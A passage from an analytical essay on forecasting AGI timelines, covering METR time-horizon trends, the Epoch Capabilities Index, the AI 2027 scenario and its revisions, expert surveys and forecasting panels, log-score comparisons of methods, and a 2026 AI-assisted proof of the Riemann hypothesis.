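Forecasts depend on those labels because the forecaster wants to know when AI will manage a task of a particular length. The longest tasks in the original set take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relationship should continue beyond them. Models could progress from week-long to year-long tasks in months if difficulty stays flat over that range, or take many years if it rises steeply. Forecasters could not foresee a steep rise from the trend so far.

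### Turning the trend into a date

Suppose a forecaster decides that AI will reach her threshold when its 50% horizon is a month of human work, about 167 hours. Starting from an eight-hour horizon, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 ÷ 8) = 4.4

This takes 18 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 31 months if it doubles every seven. Interpolating between Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 puts the eight-hour mark at around January 2026. Counting from then, her dates are mid-2027 and the summer of 2028.

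She may be much less sure of the month than of the doubling time. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year and forty years in a career.

| Horizon that matches the threshold | Doublings from eight hours | Months needed, at four per doubling | Months needed, at seven per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working week | 2.3 | 9 | 16 |
| A working month | 4.4 | 18 | 31 |
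| A working year | 8.0 | 32 | 56 |
| A career | 13.3 | 53 | 93 |

The forecast date for a month-long horizon is 13 months later at the slower speed than at the faster one. At the faster speed, a career-long horizon comes 44 months after a week-long one. The faster speed implied a week-long horizon in about October 2026, and the slower speed implied about May 2027. METR reported a week-long horizon in November 2026.

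The forecast date also depends on the required reliability. With β at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so a task of a given length reaches 80% success 9 to 16 months after it reaches 50%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it does not measure the 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks.

No horizon on this test corresponds exactly to AGI, because the tasks come from a small part of human work. They are self-contained and have answers a program can check. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

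Some of the new tasks need more judgement, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. When he uses the same models for both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

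A constant ratio of 33, or about five doublings, would delay a forecast by 20 months at four months per doubling without changing the trend's slope. Naam makes the more damaging claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. That comparison covers only four months, and his benchmark horizons are conversions from another index. He acknowledges the objections that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. But his figures are a good reason to doubt that an AI with a week-long horizon on METR's tasks can take over a week of ordinary work at a company.

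### A forecast from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the same research group as the April report on acceleration, draws on many tests instead of one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, using 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Fitting all the values together lets a forecaster compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models connect the tests. It also solves the problem of benchmarks that become too easy, since harder ones can replace them on the same scale.

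GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that line gives about 4.4 in October 2028. Since few people know what 4.4 would mean, Ho and colleagues convert capability into METR's units:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

An increase of 0.55 in a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. The forecast for October 2028 is a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, because the formula converts 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, or 11 such weeks, and 4.5 to nearly 17. At 40 hours a week, 1,900 hours is almost a working year. A reader who took "17 weeks" to mean working weeks would underestimate the forecast by a factor of about four.

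The same line implies a capability of about 3.35 and a horizon of 39 hours for November 2026, very close to the working week that METR then reported. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives only about ten hours. This is one successful forecast, made a year ahead, from a trend that Ho and colleagues expected to hold for three years. The forecast also depends on a formula fitted to METR's earlier data and on the assumption that a single number describes a model's ability. Claude models, for example, did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

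### The curve in AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of the models behind it extended METR's trend, and in many of its simulations each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, as in the chess, Go and Olympiad example.

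The blogger titotal, a physicist, criticised this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). He argued that the shape of the curve largely determined the answer, that there was little support for choosing that shape, and that the curve fitted METR's past data badly. To illustrate the first point, suppose AI's present horizon were eight minutes instead of eight hours. With a constant four-month doubling time, a month-long horizon would arrive 24 months later. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would arrive only 12 months later, and it would arrive within 40 months however low the starting point was. The forecast would then hardly depend on AI's current capability, so it would lose the main advantage of using measurements.

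Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. He defended the curve's shape with two arguments that don't rely on past data. The first is that a person who can complete a one-year project needs few new skills to complete a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier. The second is that an AI that matched people on tasks of every length would have an unlimited horizon, which steady doubling can't produce in finite time.

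Lifland's argument is a reason to expect the trend to bend upward eventually, if AI is going to match people at everything, but it doesn't show when that will happen or justify the 10% figure. The fall in the doubling time from about 210 days to 110 is evidence of some kind of acceleration. But a single change from one steady pace to a faster one would have produced much the same data, and would imply much later dates for the longest tasks.

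### Forecasts that were too slow

Trend forecasts also fail when a forecaster measures the right quantity but gets its growth wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, drafted *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using biological comparisons, including the brain and evolution estimates in Davidson's report. She then projected when a developer could afford that much computation. Her median date was around 2050.

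A crucial input was algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given result. The OpenAI figures on image recognition that Davidson used imply that this computation halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for her broader target, with the computation halving every two to three years. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others later estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for language models had halved about every eight months.

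If the requirement halves every two and a half years, it falls about fivefold over six years, but if it halves every eight months, it falls about 500-fold. Mistaking one rate for the other can outweigh much of the uncertainty about the brain. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to an earlier date, about 2040.

Cotra was too cautious again in January 2026, when she forecast the time horizon for the end of that year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She allowed for a recent speed-up and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later she wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of a working week, close to the 40-hour mark. Her forecast missed only modestly, but she had still allowed for too little acceleration.

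### Two revisions of AI 2027

The forecasts in *AI 2027* erred in both directions. In December 2025 the team behind it published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier one had, mainly because they now expected less help from AI before that point. By August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the team, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

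In November they reversed direction, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main figures. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

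Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then below 4%. All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In 2025 they had lowered their estimate of how much AI would help with progress, and their model turned out to underestimate this more than anything else.

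Such a surprise can mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the speed-up is at least 1.7-fold, and thinks METR would report a figure like this 80% of the time if the speed-up were that large. If METR would also report it 15% of the time when the true speed-up was smaller, her 4% rises to 18% by Bayes' rule. If that 15% were 5% instead, her estimate would rise to 40%. To become confident, she needs either a very reliable measurement or other evidence.

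METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot estimate the false-alarm rate well.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and was steady before and after. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The industry as a whole has not sped up twice, so Anthropic may simply have gained from the same advance a year later. On that account its progress should continue at the new speed. If AI is driving the acceleration, its progress should keep getting faster, and a year of data is too short to tell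 these apart.

How much the acceleration matters also depends on how AI research works. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) attributes growth in capability to both better methods and more computing power. To double the pace of overall progress without extra computing power, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in methods is only the square root of the speed-up in labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

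Superintelligence could follow within a year if a tenfold gain in labour keeps compounding, which Cotra calls the naive extrapolation. But her calculation assumes METR's figure is correct. The agreement with the staff's reports is weak support, because people judge their own productivity poorly.

Lifland and colleagues compared several ways of extending the new data. A straight-line extrapolation of the models' skill at choosing research directions gave July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher, and staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Keeping only the simulated futures from their old model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave February 2027. In Kokotajlo's version, that step discards more than 96% of the simulations. If the model failed because its structure is wrong, the remaining simulations may have matched by luck and be no better than the others at predicting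 what comes next.

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Another trend, in the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, appeared to speed up in 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss fell as much in six months as it had from 2022 to early 2026.

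Using the same test throughout is an advantage over the time horizon, but the new slope covers less than a year and only a few closely related models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in about March 2026 and could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. Such a backlog would produce a steep fall that ends when the company has caught up. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, only that anyone proposing a more dramatic cause should first rule it out.

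Loss also does not translate directly into ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve and notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems by trial and error. METR's time horizon measures the combined effect of both stages.

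The broader indices of capability did not break from their trends when OpenAI's loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a hypothesis that METR proposed on 5 December 2026 to explain this. Under the hypothesis, models differ in how much they gain from writing a longer answer, so one that predicts text much better need not be equally far ahead once every model has room to reason. A forecaster who inferred a sevenfold faster approach to AGI from a sevenfold faster fall in loss would be assuming a link that the 2026 data do not show.

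## Forecasts from expert surveys and panels

A trend in test scores gives a date for AGI only after someone has decided which score would count as AGI. Survey respondents make that decision themselves and can also consider things that no benchmark measures, such as unpublished results or how hard it is to build a robot that can fix a pipe. But they rarely have to explain their answers, so it is hard to tell which ones are guesses.

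### From three answers to one date

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have recently published at leading venues. These were two conferences at first, and have been five conferences and a journal since 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the project contacted about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI's dangers would not be especially likely to respond.

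Half the respondents give the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half give the probability that it will be reached by three fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This distribution is a smooth curve for waiting times, and its hazard rate can rise, fall or stay constant. AI Impacts then averages the curves, so the group's probability by 2040 is the mean of the individual probabilities by that year, and the group's median date is the year in which the mean probability reaches 50%.

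Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. Suppose five respondents give a milestone a 90%, 60%, 20%, 10% and 5% chance of arriving by 2040. The mean is 37%, but the median is 20%, because the mean gives more influence to a confident minority.

The fitting matters most for distant dates. A respondent might give a milestone a 20% chance within 50 years. If her hazard rate is constant, she reaches a 50% chance after 155 years. Another gamma curve, with a rising hazard rate, also passes through 20% at 50 years but reaches 50% after only 102. The only other evidence for choosing between the curves is her two other answers, both for shorter periods in which she thinks the milestone even less likely.

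| Round | Respondents | Median for high-level machine intelligence | Median for full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 (45 years away) | 2136 (120 years away) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (38 years away) | 2164 (142 years away) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 (24 years away) | 2116 (93 years away) |

Respondents' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. The forecast date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, but the expected wait shrank by a similar proportion, 35% compared with 37% for high-level machine intelligence.

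Researchers changed their forecasts much less for specific tasks than for general human-level ability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares forecasts for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, that appeared in both survey rounds. On average, the expected date moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of the 32 tasks it moved later. This is odd if researchers base their forecasts of general human-level ability on when AI will have the specific abilities it requires. They may instead rely on a general impression of how fast AI is moving, which a product like ChatGPT can quickly change.

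Surveying more people does not correct for a mistaken impression they all share. Suppose each respondent's date is wrong by about 20 years for reasons particular to that person, and by another 15 years because the whole field has read the same papers and seen the same products. Averaging the answers of the 1,714 people who were asked about high-level machine intelligence in 2023 and responded shrinks the individual error to about six months but leaves the shared 15-year error unchanged. The 2023 forecast has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one only because more people answered, and their individual predictions were still far apart.

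Bias in who responds is probably a smaller problem. Researchers who earned their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to answer, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. Grace says the forecasts should count as "rough estimates" in any case.

### Two questions with nearly the same meaning

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to forecast either high-level machine intelligence or full automation of labor. The two groups should therefore hold the same opinions on average, so the gap of about seventy years between their answers must come from the questions. The gap has exceeded sixty years in every round from 2016 to 2023.

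Grace and her colleagues do not know the cause, but they identify two differences besides the definitions. Only the people forecasting high-level machine intelligence were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people forecasting full automation first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last. They had therefore just pictured one of the hardest jobs to automate when they reached the main question. People asked about "every task" had no such prompt and may have pictured typical tasks instead.

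Forecasts also depend on the format of the answer. In 2023, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away among people who named a year for each probability, and 34 years away among people who gave a probability for each year. Changing the format moved the median by 17 years, more than the events of 2022 and 2023 did. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern.

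These gaps suggest that most respondents had no settled date in mind and produced one in response to the wording. The survey produced both the 2047 and 2116 medians, and nothing in it shows which one reflects what researchers believe. A forecaster who quotes only 2047 should state enough uncertainty to cover 2116. Changes between rounds are more reliable than the dates, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical and used the same mix of formats each time.

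### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers by running a four-month tournament in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the results for AI. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The rest were experts on AI or on other large risks. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. The Institute could not wait decades to score long-range forecasts. For those questions, it rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, which encourages careful thought but also rewards agreement.

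One question asked when a single system would be able to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play

The median superforecaster said 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The median expert said 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. Discussion reduced the spread of the superforecasters' dates by 38%, but the spread among AI specialists grew by 35%. Only nine specialists answered.

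The participants were still inconsistent after four months of deliberation. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arrive within the next fifty years, or by 2072. Their median probability of world output growing by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% for the period to 2070 but 3% for the period to 2100, although the longer period includes the shorter one. Their forecasts also differed between two descriptions of AGI. They gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when the Institute defined it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. These forecasts are compatible if Bostrom's standard is lower than the Institute's, but people may also give lower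 probabilities when they have to picture the consequences.

### The LEAP panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists. The panel considered AGI in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Davidson's definition requires AGI only to match people, but at no greater cost.

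The median expert date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster date is 2047. But these dates are conditional on more than half of LEAP's panellists agreeing, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster each give that an 80% chance. To get the overall probability of AGI by a given year, a reader has to multiply:

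| Year | Expert probability if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since it multiplies medians that may come from different people, but 2050 is still several years too early as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The panel could also take a while to agree that AGI had arrived, so its date may be later than the date when the capability first appears.

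Superforecasters' AGI forecasts were 14 years later than experts' in the 2022 tournament and are three years earlier in LEAP. The definitions and participants differ, so the size of the change means little, but superforecasters no longer look more sceptical than experts. The Institute does not report an AGI date for the public, but it does compare the public, experts and superforecasters on METR's time horizon at 80% reliability and on statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale of technological importance, where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8.

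| Median or mean forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's importance in 2040, as forecast in mid-2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| AI's importance in 2040, as forecast in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the wave opened. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of the year would take 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which is the pace METR reported for 2019 to 2025. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another 1.2 doublings, yet the median expert thought this would take until 2030. That implies a doubling time of about two and a half years or longer, and the public's forecast implies about seven years.

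Such a slowdown would have to begin almost exactly when the short-range question ends. A forecaster could have good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of money or electricity, but it is more likely that people answered the first question by extending METR's chart and the second from a general sense of how hard a full day's work is. Even the first forecast was too cautious. On 8 May, while the wave was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. That was above the public's forecast for December and close to the other two.

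LEAP also has framing problems. One of its questions describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI. If so, respondents who expect much less have no suitable option, and a large share choosing "slow" would not mean that the panel expects slow progress in the ordinary sense.

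The next two waves asked about consequences instead of dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The following wave covered benefits, including average life satisfaction around the world. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that most median forecasts of life satisfaction in 2040 are close to the present level however fast AI advances. Respondents argued that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly changed the trend.

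### How the forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. But panels also forecast nearer events, and the outcomes of some are now known. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined LEAP as a forecaster in August 2025, compared predictions with results. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

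| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
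| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests, so the typical forecaster missed by more than he did. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but AI got within three percentage points of that more than three years early.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also judged progress in percentage points, which are the wrong units for low scores. When a model's underlying ability rises steadily, a low score tends to grow by a constant factor, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the rise from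 2% to 4% and then expects a rise from 10% to 12% will predict far too little progress. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

The AI Impacts survey of December 2024, published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, contains an even larger miss. Todd reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By his account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in the month the results came out, 28 years ahead of that date, though formal validation could take several years. If the hazard rate is constant, a median wait of 30 years implies about a 4% chance of success within the first 21 months.

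LEAP's experts did better on a similar question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That condition is easier to meet, because a human mathematician could do it with AI's help. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and finding something new.

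Todd's comparison makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they are. He scored the questions in October, when several still had deadlines at the end of 2026, so his comparison has the early bias that Lehmann found on Metaculus. Todd's boldest forecast, $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, was still open and looked too high. The misses are also related, since the same new models raised the scores in mathematics and in programming. They are more like one large surprise about the pace of progress in 2025 and 2026 than several separate ones. But neither point can explain a score of 94% where a relatively optimistic forecaster expected 32%.

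### Where caution was right

Most forecasters also expected AI to have had no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has not. Economists still disagree about whether AI has made it harder for young people to find work in the occupations most exposed to it. The panels gave a much better forecast than someone might have made after hearing only that AI would soon score above 90% on FrontierMath, since that person could easily have predicted mass unemployment in 2026.

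This success is weaker evidence of skill than it may seem, because large changes in output or employment are rare. A person who always predicts "about the same as last year" will usually be right about the economy, but would have been badly wrong about benchmarks. Cautious forecasts of AI companies' revenue were also too low, which is compatible with accurate forecasts for the wider economy. Revenue of $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output, so it can grow much faster than forecasters expect without visibly changing world output.

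The panels have underestimated the speed of AI progress, which is a good reason to move their AGI dates earlier, but their record doesn't justify dividing the remaining time by a fixed number. Todd expected near-perfect FrontierMath scores about five years after he joined LEAP, and they came after about one. If AGI also arrived five times as fast as the median expert expects, LEAP's date would move from 2050 to 2031. But the panels made their worst errors on tests with definite answers, where METR's horizons have also grown fastest. LEAP's AGI has to handle every non-physical occupation, including work whose quality only other people can judge. On questions closer to that kind of work, such as the share of tasks people do with AI's help, the forecasts were off by less than half.

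### Whether surveys are independent evidence

Changes between survey rounds are evidence that respondents consider more than how long AGI has failed to arrive. If they considered only that, their forecasts would add nothing to Gott's or Laplace's. Between 2016 and 2023, AI Impacts' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2047, while the median under Gott's rule with a 1956 start moved from 2076 to 2090. Respondents were reacting to what AI could do, which the sparse record of past milestones leaves out.

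Researchers may be extrapolating a trend, with their own impressions as the data. In 2023 AI Impacts again asked them Hanson's question about how far their branch had come towards human level. If progress continues at a constant pace, their answers put the typical branch at human level in 19 years. When asked directly, respondents put high-level machine intelligence 24 years away and full automation of labor 93 years away. The 19- and 24-year figures could be close either because researchers extrapolate from the progress they have seen when they answer the direct question, or because both answers express the same general optimism. The constant pace is doubtful, because 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first.

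Forecasters also borrow from one another. Hadshar lists the arguments teams made in the 2022 tournament, and several were about other people's opinions. Some teams cited Cotra's report on biological anchors. Others argued that forecasts had recently moved earlier, or that people who spend a lot of time on the subject tend to expect AGI sooner. Treating a survey and Cotra's model as independent when they agree may therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

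Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But these methods are not independent enough to support that argument. The same few products and benchmark results shifted all of their forecasts within a few years, and people who build the models also take part in surveys and read prediction markets. If those benchmark results overstate how useful AI is at ordinary work, all three methods will give dates that are too early.

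Surveys still provide information that the other methods lack. They cover tasks with no series of measurements to extend, such as surgery or retail work, and they show how much informed people disagree, which a single fitted line does not. Their main practical weakness is that they go out of date quickly. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its 2024 results, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues were still citing the October 2023 survey as the most recent large one. By then, the best models could do software tasks more than a hundred times as long as those GPT-4 could do in 2023.

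## The methods tested on the same past questions

Several hard questions about AI and mathematics were open at the end of 2024 and now have answers, such as whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 and whether anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. To compare the methods fairly, a forecaster has to apply each one using only what people knew at the time, then check how much probability it gave to what happened.

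### The logarithmic score

The comparison needs a rule for marking probabilities. The logarithmic score is

score = log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 100% scores 0, one who gave it 50% scores −1, and one who gave it 25% scores −2. Each further halving lowers the score by another point, and a forecaster who ruled the outcome out scores minus infinity. The gap between two methods' scores also shows how far Bayes' rule should shift belief between them. For example, a gap of three points multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring method by eight.

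Exaggerating lowers a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A person who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect an average score of −0.72 if she says 20%, but −0.92 if she says 5%. Forecasting tournaments more often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. When an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get nearly the same Brier score, but their logarithmic scores differ by almost seven points. That matters here because several of the forecasts were for unlikely events.

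### Gold at the Olympiad

In 2019, researchers announced the IMO Grand Challenge, to build an AI that could win gold at the Olympiad. By the end of 2024, five years had passed without success, so Gott's rule gave a 1/6 chance (17%) of success in 2025. An AI succeeded that July. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a tracker of public predictions, records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

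The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Their scores are −5.4 and −3.5, against −2.6 for Gott's rule. But their forecasts were two years older than the rule's. As Hadshar notes, participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Applied on that date to the period up to the end of 2025, Gott's rule would have given about 51% and scored −1.0, so both groups trail it by more when the dates match.

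The rule did well here mainly because the challenge was new. It had given a probability of 1/2 for 2021, 1/3 for 2022, 1/4 for 2023 and 1/5 for 2024, and AI won no gold in those years. If the forecaster had started counting in 1959, the year of the first Olympiad, she would have given 1/66 for 2025 and scored −6.0, below the superforecasters.

A forecaster who looked at measurements had much better information. In July 2024, DeepMind's systems scored 28 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems, while human contestants get nine hours in total. Even a forecaster who expected no improvement should have taken the possibility of gold in 2025 seriously, because the difficulty of the problems and the cut-off for gold vary from year to year. It would be wrong to make up an exact percentage for that forecaster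 now, because we already know the result.

The tournament does properly test trend extrapolation on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' forecasts on 38 settled questions with a formula that extended the current trend. Neither the typical participant nor the group's median forecast beat the formula. The institute points out that many questions were about slow-moving quantities, or about rare events that did not happen, which suit a simple formula.

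### What AI proved in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero. The answer determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

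The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct and proves the right statement. Several independently written programs had checked the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors. The proof also covers a generalized form of the hypothesis for a family of related functions.

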